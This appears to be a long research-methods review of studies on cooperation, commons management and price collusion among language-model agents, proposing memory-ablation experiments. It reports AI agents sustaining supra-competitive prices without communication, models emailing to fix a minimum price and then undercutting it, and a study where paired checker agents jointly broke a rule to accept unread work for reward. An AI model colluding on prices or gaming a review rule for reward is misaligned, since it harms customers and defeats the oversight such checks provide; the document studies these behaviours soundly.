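*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, cites Pal and colleagues for the finding that cooperation hardly depends on how likely another round is. An agent that calculates its long-run payoff should be more willing to repair a relationship when more rounds are likely, so this finding suggests habit more than calculation. It doesn't show whether the habit is a disposition, because changing the chance of another round doesn't change the history the agent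 sees.

In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), models generate whole strategies with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, and the strategies then play each other. Neutral strategies cooperated with each other 100% of the time when Claude 4.6 wrote them, 99.9% when Gemini 3.1 Pro did and 88.3% when GPT-5.4 Mini did. These games had no accidental defections, so two strategies that both begin by cooperating may never have faced a defection to forgive.

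When cooperative strategies met aggressive ones, they faced defections, and their cooperation rate dropped from at least 99% to 63% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 30% for Claude 4.6, 9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3% for GPT-5.4 Mini. The strategies therefore retaliate, some of them strongly. But a model that writes a retaliatory strategy may not retaliate when it chooses each move from a prompt.

### When the partner changes every round

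Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and two weaker models, and told each to maximise its own points. In the Repetition version, an agent kept the same partner or partners and saw everyone's moves from the last three rounds. In the two Reputation versions, it met randomly chosen partners in every round. In the narrower of these, it saw what its current partner had done in the last three rounds. In the wider one, it also saw recent rounds played by its partner's previous partners, and by the agents they had met.

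The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved, where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. We calculated each game's figures from the published average payoffs.

| Share of possible gain (%) | Same partner | New partners, narrow record | New partners, wide record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 77 | 41 | 36 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 36 | 4 | 2 |
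| Trust game | 89 | 67 | 43 |
| Public goods game | 33 | 17 | 10 |
| Average | 59 | 32 | 23 |

The agents with new partners had a record of how each partner had treated other agents, so a missing history can't explain the drop. A defection in the narrow version of this record might have been fair punishment of an agent that had defected before. The wide version should have helped agents recognise such cases, yet they did worse with it. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the extra information, or their wording of it, does more harm than good.

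In the Reputation versions, agents defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. This isn't evidence that the models retaliate, because the partner had usually defected against someone else. The agents also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history yet.

Tewolde and colleagues also tried windows of two, three and four rounds in the prisoner's dilemma. With a fixed partner, the average payoffs were 1.85, 1.77 and 1.85, and they conclude that the window makes no difference under repetition. However, their scoring gives early rounds more weight, because later rounds are less likely to take place. The first three of the 15 rounds make up about half of the score, and in those rounds a two-round window and a four-round window show the same history. The test also did not include the longer windows at which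 cooperation fell most in *The Memory Curse*.

They report that shorter windows went with more cooperation when partners changed, but this pattern is weak. In the wide version, average payoffs were 1.54, 1.36 and 1.41 with two, three and four rounds visible, so they did not fall steadily as the window grew. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning had the highest payoff of the six models with two and four rounds visible, but the lowest with three. It's hard to see why memory length would have such an effect, so variation between runs is a more likely reason.

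Cooperation doesn't always collapse when partners change. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared open-source models with people in a similar setting. Several models cooperated more than 80% of the time, while people averaged 28.5%. In these games, an agent with memory played against an agent without memory and knew that its opponent would change. An opponent that remembers nothing can't punish a past defection, so these models weren't cooperating out of fear of retaliation. Whether they were forgiving depends on how often their opponents defected.

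### A test with one defection

Researchers can test whether an agent forgives a defection or merely loses sight of it because of a limited history window. A scripted partner defects in round 5 and cooperates in every other round. The agent sees only the last ten rounds, with no point totals, summary or notes. The game runs for 30 rounds, but the agent isn't told when it will end. The defection appears in the prompts for rounds 6 to 15 and drops out in round 16. In general, a defection in round $d$ drops out of a $w$-round window in round $d+w+1$.

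The partner should follow a fixed list of moves. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses 13 scripted strategies and treats the opponent's behaviour as identical for every model. This holds for a partner that always defects, but a partner that copies the agent's last move behaves differently with each agent. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, changed the opponent's whole strategy mid-game and found that models adapted within a few rounds. A single defection is easier to interpret than a change of strategy because the partner behaves the same way before and after it.

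If the agent cooperates before round 5 and defects in round 6, the timing of its return to cooperation helps to explain why:

| Cooperation returns | Likely explanation | Extra run |
|---|---|---|
| Between rounds 7 and 15 | Forgiveness, since the defection is still visible | A 20-round window, which should not delay the return |
| In round 16 | The window | A six-round window, which should move the return to round 12 |
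| Not by round 30 | A fixed rule, or the agent's own visible retaliations | The same game, with those retaliations replaced by cooperation in round 16 |

An agent that copied its partner's last move would also return to cooperation in round 7. Such an agent is forgiving in a sense, but it ignores all earlier moves.

The test needs many runs. If an agent had a 10% chance of resuming cooperation in each round from round 7 on, it would first do so in round 16 in about 4% of runs. If it does so in 40% of runs, coincidence is a poor explanation. At temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers, a scripted game will go almost the same way each time, so the runs should use different labels or wording. Researchers should also run a control in which the partner never defects, because an agent that defects just as often there isn't retaliating.

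The case where cooperation never returns is the hardest to interpret. By round 16, the prompt shows ten rounds in which the agent defected and its partner cooperated. The prompt would be the same if the partner had never defected and the agent had started exploiting it in round 6. Since the model has no other memory, the partner's defection can now influence the model only through the retaliations that followed from it.

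Replacing those retaliations in the record with cooperation gives the agent the same prompt as in an undisturbed game. If it then cooperates, seeing its own retaliations was keeping the conflict going. If it still defects, it is following a rule that doesn't depend on the betrayal, such as defecting in later rounds, and it should also defect in the control games.

Visible retaliations could keep an agent defecting because the agent continues the pattern in its prompt, or because the record shows that defecting goes unpunished. To help distinguish these explanations, a further run can leave the record unedited and have the partner copy the agent's last move from round 16 onward. An agent that was exploiting its partner then has a reason to stop, while one that is only continuing a pattern will probably keep defecting.

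Not all published designs allow this test. In the ten-round games of Akata and colleagues, a defection in round 5 would stay in view until the end. In the tournaments of Payne and Alloui-Cros, it would leave view in round 26, but only about 7% of matches would last that long, even with the lowest chance of ending. The three-round window in *CoopEval* would drop it in round 9 of 15, early enough to observe what the model does next.

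If the prompt includes a summary such as "your partner has defected once so far", the model can still see that the defection happened, so its behavior should not change in round 16. A vaguer summary, such as "your partner mostly cooperates", could hide the defection before round 16 if it replaces the list of moves. Cooperation might then return in the round when the code rewrites the summary, so researchers should log when each rewrite occurs.

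A reflection can have a stronger effect because it stores an interpretation. If the agent writes "this partner can't be trusted" after round 5, that sentence may keep it defecting long after round 16. An agent that would have resumed cooperating with a plain window would then appear to follow a fixed rule. If it writes "that was probably a mistake", it may cooperate again by round 7. To measure the reflection's effect, researchers can copy the game at round 16 and continue one copy with the reflection and the other without it. If cooperation returns only in the copy without it, the reflection was sustaining the retaliation.

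## Checking claims that a model sustains a shared resource

A claim that a model can manage a fishery usually rests on how many months the fish last. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, introduced a widely reused test called GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation. Five agents running on the same language model share a lake, a pasture or a river for up to 12 simulated months. Piatti and colleagues concluded that only the most powerful models could sustain the resource. To judge whether the models themselves explain this result, a reader needs to know what information the agents kept from one month to the next and whether anyone varied it.

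### One month at the lake

The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month goes roughly as follows:

1. The code builds a prompt for each agent from the rules, the date, a list of "key memories" and a question about how many tons to catch. One of the memories gives the current stock.
2. All five agents choose at once. If they ask for more than the lake holds, the code hands out the fish at random, one ton at a time. It then stores what each agent wanted and what it got.
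3. The agents meet. A scripted mayor announces everyone's catch, and the agents discuss it with their key memories in the prompt.
4. Each agent rereads the conversation and writes a sentence about anything it needs to remember for its planning. The code stores the sentence.
5. As in the virtual town of Park and colleagues, a reflection step turns stored memories into general insights.
6. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. Next month's key memories can include past catches, agreed limits and insights.

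Piatti and colleagues don't state how the code chooses the key memories or how many it shows. They adapted their agent from the one in the virtual town, so it may use the same retrieval score, but a reader would have to confirm this in the published code.

The agent receives the lake's current stock as one of its memories, so an experimenter who empties the memory list also hides the stock level. Before any ablation, the experimenter should move this figure to a fixed line elsewhere in the prompt.

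### What an agent needs to remember

If the lake holds $h$ tons and the agents catch $x$ tons in total, next month's stock is

$$h' = \min\bigl(100,\ 2(h-x)\bigr)$$

The stock doesn't shrink as long as the total catch is at most $h/2$, or $h/10$ for each of the five agents. That is 10 tons each when the lake is full and 8 tons each when it holds 80 tons. An agent that sees the rules and the current stock can work this out without remembering anything.

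Memory is useful mainly for predicting what the other four agents will do. A catch of 10 tons is sustainable only if the others limit their catches similarly, and an agent that remembers last month's discussion knows what they promised and whether they have kept such promises before.

Memory can also do harm. In one published example, an agent remembers that the community agreed on a maximum of 10 tons per person. Suppose one agent catches 11 tons in the first month, and everyone catches exactly 10 after that. The stock at the start of each month would be 100, 98, 96, 92, 84, 68 and 36 tons, and the agents would empty the lake in the seventh month, because any shortfall from 100 doubles every month when the total catch is 50 tons. Agents that forgot the agreement and took a tenth of the current stock each would not empty the lake.

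### The original ranking

In their 2024 study, Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each scenario. GPT-4o had the highest overall survival rate, with the resource lasting all 12 months in 53.3% of its runs. The models are now several generations old, so the ranking is mostly of historical interest.

| Runs that lasted 12 months | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
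| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 8 of 15 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 7 of 15 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Qwen-110B | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 15 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 15 |

No other model lasted 12 months in any run. The top three totals differ by only two runs, which is too few to rank the models. The three scenarios have the same mathematics, yet GPT-4-turbo always sustained the fish and never sustained the pasture. Claude 3 Opus did well with the pasture but left the river with no clean water in the first month of every run. So even with the memory code unchanged, "sustains a shared resource" is too broad a description of these models.

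Most of the lowest-scoring models failed in the first month. In the fishery, for example, agents running on Llama-3-70B, Mistral-7B and Claude 3 Haiku caught an average of 20 tons each that month, which emptied the lake and ended every run. The published prompt for the first month lists only one memory, the current stock. GovSim's notes, reflections and retrieval therefore can't explain these failures, although the wording of the prompt might. Memory design could only have affected the models that got past the first month.

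Piatti and colleagues also tested the models outside the simulation, with the current stock as their only memory. Across models, the share of sustainable choices in this test predicted average survival time well ($R^2 = 0.92$). The correlation mostly reflects the difference between models that empty the resource at once and those that don't, because the test uses nearly the same prompt as the first month of the simulation, when most of the models failed. It is therefore evidence that this difference comes from the models rather than their memories, but it provides much less evidence about the order of the models that survived longer.

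Another of these tests shows that an agent can calculate the sustainable limit correctly and still exceed it. In the fishery version, Llama-3-70B was right every time when it had to calculate the largest sustainable catch, assuming that everyone caught the same amount. When it had to choose its own catch, only 4% of its choices were sustainable.

### What the original study varied

Piatti and colleagues never varied the memory design. None of their experiments removed reflection, changed the retrieval rule or limited how many past months an agent could see. They did change three other things, each of which also affected what the agents remembered.

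One ablation removed the monthly discussion for the four models that survived in more than 10% of runs. Without a discussion, an agent has no conversation to take notes on and no agreed limit to store. It may also lose the mayor's report of the other agents' catches. The ablation therefore measures the combined effect of talking and of remembering what the agents said. An experimenter could separate the two by keeping the discussion and discarding the notes, or by skipping the discussion and still storing an agreed limit in the agents' memories.

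Removing communication had a small and inconsistent effect on survival, although the study's abstract describes communication as critical. Average survival was shorter in 5 of the 12 combinations of model and scenario, longer in 5 and unchanged in 2. On average, the resource lasted one month less (p = 0.109). Stronger evidence that communication matters is that over-usage, the share of catches above the sustainable limit, rose by about 22 percentage points without it.

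The published over-usage figures may be wrong. Agents running on Claude 3 Haiku emptied the lake in the first month of every run, and their published over-usage is 35.71%, with no variation between runs. With five catches in a run, the published formula can only give multiples of 20%. The figure equals 5/14, so the code may have divided by 14 logged events, including turns in the discussion. If so, removing the discussion would raise over-usage even if the agents caught the same amounts. An error of that size could explain why GPT-4o's over-usage rose from 24.61% to 57.73% in the pasture when discussion was removed, but not why it rose from 0.35% to 31.67% in the fishery.

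Universalization is the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. Piatti and colleagues implemented it by adding a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. The code updated that amount every month. Average survival time rose by four months, and in the fishery, Llama-3-70B's survival time rose from one month to 12 in all five runs.

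The study presents this as a change in moral reasoning, but it is also the closest thing in the study to a memory experiment. Adding one sentence to the agents' memory completely changed the result for some models. That sentence also gave the agents a number they would otherwise have had to calculate, so the original comparison can't show whether the principle or the number helped.

In one experiment, four agents managed the resource for three months before a fifth joined. The newcomer had not seen the earlier interactions, so this experiment did vary who had a memory of the past. But its prompt also described it as indifferent to the future of the fish and willing to break rules. With GPT-4o, the number of runs in which the resource survived fell from 8 of 15 to 5. Either the missing history or the selfish goal could have caused the drop. Testing a selfish newcomer that can read the group's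 history and an ordinary newcomer that can't would separate the two explanations.

### Three reproductions on the same platform

At least three groups have since repeated parts of the study. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, ran the fishery three times with each of eight original models and four new ones. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, added models trained to reason before they answer. Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, focused on recent small open models.

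| | New models include | "Only the strongest models succeed" | Universalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvo and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini, two small Qwen2.5 models | Held for the original models; DeepSeek-V3 also succeeded | Helped most models that had failed |
| van Erven and colleagues | Phi-4, DeepSeek-R1 and a distilled version | Largely held; reasoning models beat general models of similar size | Older models gained most from explicit limits |
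| Silverio et al. | Phi-4 and small distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 | Failed; a 14-billion-parameter model succeeded | Helped, mainly because of the number |

Together, these results suggest that success in GovSim depends on a model's training as well as its size. Silverio et al. also largely settle the question about universalization, because prompts with explicit numbers consistently worked better than abstract ethical ones.

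The secondary figures are less reliable than the pass or fail results. Curvo and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B's agents gained an average of 30 tons each in one-month runs, but five agents can't take 150 tons from a lake that holds 100. They also report 100% over-usage for Llama-3-70B, compared with 39% in the original fishery. This difference supports the suspicion that the original calculation counted more than catches.

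Curvo and colleagues also changed the story to one in which housemates have to remove trash before it makes the house unlivable, while keeping what they describe as the same mathematical structure. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-2-13B had emptied the lake in the first month, but they kept the house habitable for 12 months in every run. Curvo and colleagues attribute the difference to loss aversion, the tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. A simpler possibility is that these models tend to name large numbers, which would empty the lake in the first story and remove more trash in the second. Asking them for a number in a neutral task with the same range would help test this.

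The mixed groups provide better evidence that later behaviour depends on what happens in the discussion. A GPT-4o-mini agent placed among four DeepSeek-V3 agents took too much at first, 20 tons in one published example, and then cut back after the others objected. All three runs with this group lasted 12 months. Groups made up only of GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake before the first discussion, so the agents could not learn from one. A survival time of one month is therefore no evidence about how a model would use its memory.

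Curvo and colleagues cloned the GovSim repository, repaired it and kept the standard configuration. The other two groups also built on the framework, so they probably inherited its memory code, though a reader should check their repositories to confirm this. If all three studies used the same memory code, they can't detect an effect of memory design, and a difference between models could come from the models themselves or from how well each works with GovSim's memory. More reproductions with the same memory would measure the difference more precisely but could not separate the two causes.

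### Leaders, laws and newer models

Later work on the platform has mostly varied how the agents govern themselves. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner and colleagues (2026) compared groups with elected leaders, groups with fixed or appointed leaders, and groups with none. Groups with elected leaders had the best survival and welfare, and the agents most often elected candidates whose goal was to maximise the group's reward.

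A leader's policy guides the agents through the harvest and the discussion, so it may partly substitute for a stored agreement. An experimenter could test this by giving a leaderless group the same policy text. If survival rises just as much, the benefit comes from a written plan in the prompt rather than from elections.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen 3.5 122B. Agents could propose laws as short computer programs and vote on them. Each agent also needed 7 tons a round to avoid falling into poverty and leaving the game, so survival rates aren't directly comparable with those in the original study.

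With a full-sized lake, 21 of 40 runs without laws lasted 12 rounds with no agent starving, compared with 30 with laws. The difference was significant before correction for the study's six comparisons (p = 0.035) but not after (p = 0.211). Even in these favourable conditions, newer models often failed. When the lake shrank until it could no longer feed all five agents, laws made almost no difference.

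None of Rehm's main comparisons changes the agents' memory, but a law is a form of memory outside the agents. Once the group approves a catch limit, the code applies it in every later round, even if no agent remembers the vote. Governed groups therefore have both a decision procedure and a permanent, enforced record of its results. Testing laws that expire after one round, or laws that the agents can read but the code doesn't enforce, would help separate the effects of the two.

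The same study shows why survival alone is a poor measure of disposition. In the version with too little fish, extended reasoning and a reserve of 100 units each raised the number of successful runs from 1 in 40 to 11 in 40. All 11 successful groups with extended reasoning had removed members, while 10 of the 11 with the reserve kept everyone. Two models could likewise have identical survival rates even if one shares its catch and the other expels other members of its group.

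Rehm also replayed votes with the law and the state of the world held fixed. The same law passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent it would expel immediately, and 55% when the expulsion would happen later and the preview showed no victim. In a related test, changing one sentence in the prompt moved agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. A note in memory is also a sentence in the prompt, so it could have a similarly large effect on how much an agent harvests. Replaying the agent's catch decision for the same month, with only one stored note changed, would show whether it does.

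### Societies that run for longer

A GovSim run produces at most 12 months of memories, and many runs produce only one month. In a much longer simulation, more old events have to fit in limited space, so retrieval and summarization have more influence on what the agents know.

Alisch and colleagues repeated their 50-agent world ten times, but with only one backbone model. A study that ranks models, for instance by survival or public order, should also run several societies per model and report when each society first went wrong. If that happened before the agents had stored many memories, memory is an unlikely cause. If it happened later, the researchers can start every model from the same saved copy of the society, taken shortly before the collapse, and see which models avoid it.

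### The smallest useful set of extra runs

GovSim's ranking would count as evidence of disposition if it survived reasonable changes to the memory. Models that empty the resource in the first month can be left out, because memory can't have caused that result. For the others, three versions are enough for a first test:

| Memory version | What the agent reads about earlier months | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
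| As released | Whatever GovSim selects, including the agent's own notes and reflections | Repeats the published ranking |
| Plain log | Stocks and catches from the last three months, and last month's discussion word for word | Removes the model's own notes |
| Current stock only | Nothing | Shows whether memory matters at all |

All three versions should state the current stock outside the memory and keep the monthly discussion. They should also use a temperature above 0, unlike the original runs. A small pilot should identify a scenario in which the models sometimes fail, because GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo both survived every run of the original fishery and so couldn't be distinguished.

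With 20 runs per condition, an experimenter has about an 80% chance of distinguishing a model that sustains the resource in 90% of runs from one that sustains it in 50%. Testing four models in three versions would take 240 runs. At the 2024 price of about $5 for a full GPT-4o run, this would cost roughly $1,200, less than the $1,500 that Piatti and colleagues spent on commercial models. A claim about shared resources in general would need a second scenario, and so twice as many runs, because the original ranking changed so much between the lake, the pasture and the river.

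If the models rank in the same order with the released memory and the plain log, the ranking probably doesn't depend on how each model writes about its past. If the order changes, the ranking with the released memory describes the models only in combination with GovSim's memory. The version with only the current stock is a fair test of whether a model restrains itself when it sees how many fish are left, but it can't test whether an agent would keep an agreement, because the agent can't remember making one.

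A replay can test for the harmful kind of memory described above. Each model takes over in month 5, with 84 tons in the lake, and answers once with a stored note that everyone agreed to catch 10 tons each and once without it. The largest whole-number catch that the five agents can sustain at this point is 8 tons each. A model that answers 10 with the note and 8 without it is following an outdated agreement, while a model that answers 20 both times has a problem that changing its memory is unlikely to fix. Each answer takes one model call, so the test can also include models that would have emptied the lake in month 1.

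## Checking claims that models collude on prices

Sellers who compete on price are in a social dilemma too. Each can gain by undercutting the others, but if all of them do, they all earn less than if they had kept prices high. Studies of AI pricing agents often describe prices above the competitive level as collusion, even when the agents never communicate. But a seller might also charge such prices out of habit, or because it has failed to find the most profitable price. Removing the agents' memory helps tell these explanations apart.

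### Why collusion needs a memory

Many pricing studies use a simulated market with two sellers of slightly different products. Each unit costs 1 to produce, and customers can buy from either seller or from neither. When the sellers charge $p_1$ and $p_2$, seller $i$ sells

$$q_i = 100\,\frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}$$

units per period. If each seller picks its best price given the other's, both charge about 1.47 and earn 22.3 per period, which is the competitive benchmark. If a single owner controlled both, it would charge 1.92 for each product and earn 33.75 on each, which is the monopoly benchmark.

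At 1.92, each seller is tempted to cheat. Cutting its price to about 1.66 for one period would earn it 41.2, a gain of about 7.4. But if both sellers then charge the competitive price forever, the cheater loses about 11.5 in every later period. Let $\delta$ be the weight a seller gives to the next period's profit relative to this period's. Cheating doesn't pay if

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\times 11.5 \ge 7.4,$$

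or $\delta$ of at least about 0.39.

This threat works only if the rival learns about the price cut and reacts. A rival that can't see earlier periods can't base its price on whether anyone cheated, so it can't punish cheating. If two sellers still charge 1.92 without any memory, fear of punishment is not a good explanation for that price.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studied this market with Q-learning, in which a program learns the value of each action in each situation by trial and error. In the main experiment, the programs remembered only the two prices from the previous period. Their profits were 70–90% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. When the programs remembered no prices, profits exceeded the competitive level by only slightly more than the limited choice of prices would cause by itself.

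The researchers tested for punishment by forcing one program to cut its price for one period. The other program responded by cutting its own price, and prices then returned gradually to their earlier level, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money overall in more than 95% of cases.

Agents that remembered only one period could still sustain a punishment for several periods, because the low prices of one period became the memory in the next. Shortening a language model's price history from 100 periods to ten may therefore have no effect on collusion. To test whether collusion depends on the history, a study needs a condition with no history.

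High prices can also arise between sellers that keep no record of each other's prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested several standard learning rules in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. One rule, UCB, favours prices that have earned high profits or that it has rarely tried. Two sellers using UCB ended up near the highest allowed price, although each learned only from its own profits. Most of the other rules led to competitive prices.

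### Two GPT-4 sellers

The best-known claim about language models comes from Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. They used the same market as Calvano and colleagues, but GPT-4 set the prices. A run lasted 300 periods. In each period, the agent's prompt contained:

- the cost per unit and a price that no customer would exceed;
- both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, with the agent's own sales and profits;
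- two files that the agent had written in the previous period, one for its plans and one for its insights.

The agent explained its reasoning, rewrote both files and then set a price. The prompt didn't include the demand formula or mention that the rival was also a language model. The sellers could not send messages.

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, P1 and P2, that both made long-run profit the top priority. P1 also included an instruction not to do anything to undermine profitability, while P2 included a statement that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. In 21 runs with each prompt, both led to prices above the competitive level. Prices were higher with P1, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits were close to the monopoly level.

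In later versions of the paper, Fish and colleagues added a prompt that expressed a preference for earlier profit, and a test of GPT-5.2. These are the published averages over the last 50 periods:

| | Price | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.29 |
| GPT-4 with P2 | 1.69 | 28.62 |
| GPT-4 with P2, earlier profit preferred | 1.69 | 28.25 |
| GPT-5.2 with P1 | 1.79 | 27.19 |
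| Monopoly benchmark | 1.92 | 33.75 |

GPT-5.2 charged more than GPT-4 with P2 but earned less. If both GPT-5.2 sellers had always charged their average price of 1.79, each would have earned about 32.5 per period, so their prices must have varied considerably between sellers, periods or runs. The median price (1.72) was below the average price, and the median profit (29.19) was above the average profit. This suggests that a few runs had very high prices and low profits, which looks more like a failure to optimise than successful collusion.

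In theory, sellers who care less about the future find it harder to collude, but telling GPT-4 to prefer earlier profit, without saying how strongly, made almost no difference. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports a much larger effect of patience. With one recent closed-source model, the price elevation was 57% when the agents were patient and −29% when they were short-sighted.

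### Were the sellers punishing each other?

Fish and colleagues looked for punishment in the agents' plans and prices. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the plans mentioned a price war, but 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one.

They then tested whether such sentences affect prices. They reset the games to an early period, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and erased its insights. The agent's next price was higher by 0.039 on average, about 5% of the monopoly markup. When they inserted sentences about undercutting instead, the price was lower by 0.038. Both versions of the test erased the insights, so the difference between them must come from the inserted sentences. This is good evidence that what the notes say affects the next price, but not that the agents need notes to keep prices high.

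The evidence of actual punishment comes from a regression of each seller's price on both sellers' previous prices. With P1, a seller's price was about 10 cents lower if its rival's price had been 1 dollar lower in the previous period. About 48% of any change in a seller's own price carried over to the next period. With P2, the figures were 2 cents and 28%. Fish and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent with rewards and punishments.

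However, a seller that wasn't trying to punish its rival would show a similar pattern. If it always chose the most profitable response to its rival's last price, it would cut its own price in this market by about 42 cents for each dollar its rival cut, far more than the GPT-4 agents did.

The measured response also seems too weak to deter cheating. If a seller cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 for one period, the P1 figures imply that its rival would lower its own price by about 3 cents in the next period and by about half as much in the one after. This would cost the cheater about 2.6 in total, compared with the 7.4 it gained. The regression mostly reflects ordinary price movements, so the agents might punish a large cut more harshly. Forcing such a cut, as Calvano and colleagues did, would show whether they do.

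### The missing memory ablation

Fish and colleagues removed the agent's notes only in a market with a single seller. They ran GPT-4 12 times in each condition. It reached the monopoly price in 12 runs with both the plans and insights files, 12 without insights, 11 without plans and 6 without either. To keep the amount of reasoning similar, they still asked the agent to write in both files, then erased what it wrote in any file they were removing.

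A single seller has nobody to collude with, so the test shows only that notes help GPT-4 find a profitable price and that either file of notes can largely substitute for the other. The version with neither file is labeled "No Memory", but its prompt still included the last 100 periods of market data.

In their two-seller experiments, Fish and colleagues always let the agents keep notes. Their robustness checks varied the prompts, the randomness of demand, the quality of the products and the model, but not the length of the price history. The study therefore supports the claim that these agents charge high prices when they have a long price history and their own notes, but it can't show which part of the memory matters, if any.

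The later paper *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) gives its pricing agents the same two files and adapts the same prompts, so its results can't serve as an independent check on whether the files affect prices.

### Hiding the rival's prices

Bichler and colleagues come closest to running the missing ablation. They started with an agent modelled on the one from Fish and colleagues and changed one feature at a time, with five runs per version. Prices stayed high when the agent had to choose from 21 fixed prices, or give a probability for each, instead of naming any price. Hiding the rival's prices and summarizing the history moved prices furthest from the original high level, and making both changes lowered prices substantially. Results varied widely between runs, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their size.

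The agents' written plans changed too. When agents had a full history and could see rival prices, 96–99% of the plans discussed the rival, compared with 3–6% when they had a summary and rival prices were hidden.

These results fit the idea that high prices depend on watching the rival, but an agent with a record of its own sales could still detect a hidden price cut and retaliate. In the two-seller market above, a seller that charges 1.92 sells about 36 units if its rival charges the same, and about 22 if the rival cuts its price to 1.66. Lower prices might therefore mean that the agents overlooked the drop in sales, or that they react mainly to a rival's price when it is shown to them.

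Bichler and colleagues also tested agents that kept notes, saw only summaries, and updated their prices every 25 or 50 periods. When these agents played copies of themselves in the market where the cheapest seller gets every customer, prices fell close to the competitive level. Notes alone were not enough to keep prices high in this set-up. But these agents also had different prompts and chose probabilities instead of a single price, so the comparison doesn't isolate the role of notes.

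### Deleting part of a colluding pair's memory

In *Sticky Collusion*, a study outside pricing, Cahyono (2026) deleted parts of the agents' memory after they had begun to collude. Two agents check each other's work, and a rule allows them to accept it only after reading the complete log. The log never fits into their messages, so accepting breaks the rule, but it usually earns a reward. Once a pair had broken the rule together twice, Cahyono saved its history, stopped the reward without telling the agents, and continued from that point with different parts of their memory deleted. Cahyono saved 15 histories per model.

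| Episodes in which both agents broke the rule (%) | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full memory | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Past messages deleted | 0 | 100 | 45 |
| Private reflections deleted | 66 | 100 | 90 |
| Reasons for past decisions deleted | 26 | 99 | 100 |
| Everything deleted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting everything ended the collusion in every history, but deleting one part ended it in only one of nine cases. A pricing study should therefore include a condition in which the models have neither the notes nor the price history.

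The result is easy to interpret because agents with no memory follow the rule. Cahyono also tried the two-seller market with the prompts from Fish and colleagues, but could not use the results because new agents there didn't start with competitive prices, which made it impossible to distinguish lasting collusion from inertia.

### Sellers that can send messages

Communication adds another kind of memory, because old messages can record an agreement. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs, models run competing vending machines. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a round in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed for a simulated year and could email each other under pseudonyms. All three bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. After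 the others agreed, Sol lowered its price to $2.14. Reece (2026) quotes some of these details from TechCrunch.

Sol proposed the cartel and was also the first to break it, so "collusive" is a poor description of its behaviour. All three models were in the same market, so each one's behaviour also depended on the other two. Vending Times and Reece compare the models in a single set-up and don't report the same round with email switched off, old emails deleted or different notes, so readers can't use their accounts to separate a model's tendencies from the effects of its memory. Before attributing price-fixing to a model, a reader should find out from Andon Labs what the agents could store, how long emails remained readable, and in how many runs someone proposed a minimum price.

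The final bank balance doesn't show whether models colluded either. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, which covers a related benchmark, cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year. Even the top models earn only a small fraction of that, so an odd price may be a mistake rather than a sign of collusion.

Messages can also sound more collusive than the prices they propose. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* quotes a seller in a simulated auction who suggests a minimum price of 66 for something that costs 65. The game received an illegality score of 10 out of 10, although that minimum would leave a profit of only 1. Studies should therefore report both the wording of a proposal and the prices that follow it. To separate the effects of communication and memory, researchers can let sellers exchange messages in every period but delete those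 from earlier periods.

### A test with four conditions

A stronger test would switch the price history and the agents' own notes on and off independently. The two-seller market is suitable because its benchmarks are known. Each seller makes two model calls per period:

1. The first call shows the latest prices, sales and profits together with the existing notes, and asks for updated notes.
2. The second call asks for a price. It shows the history, the notes, both or neither, depending on the condition.

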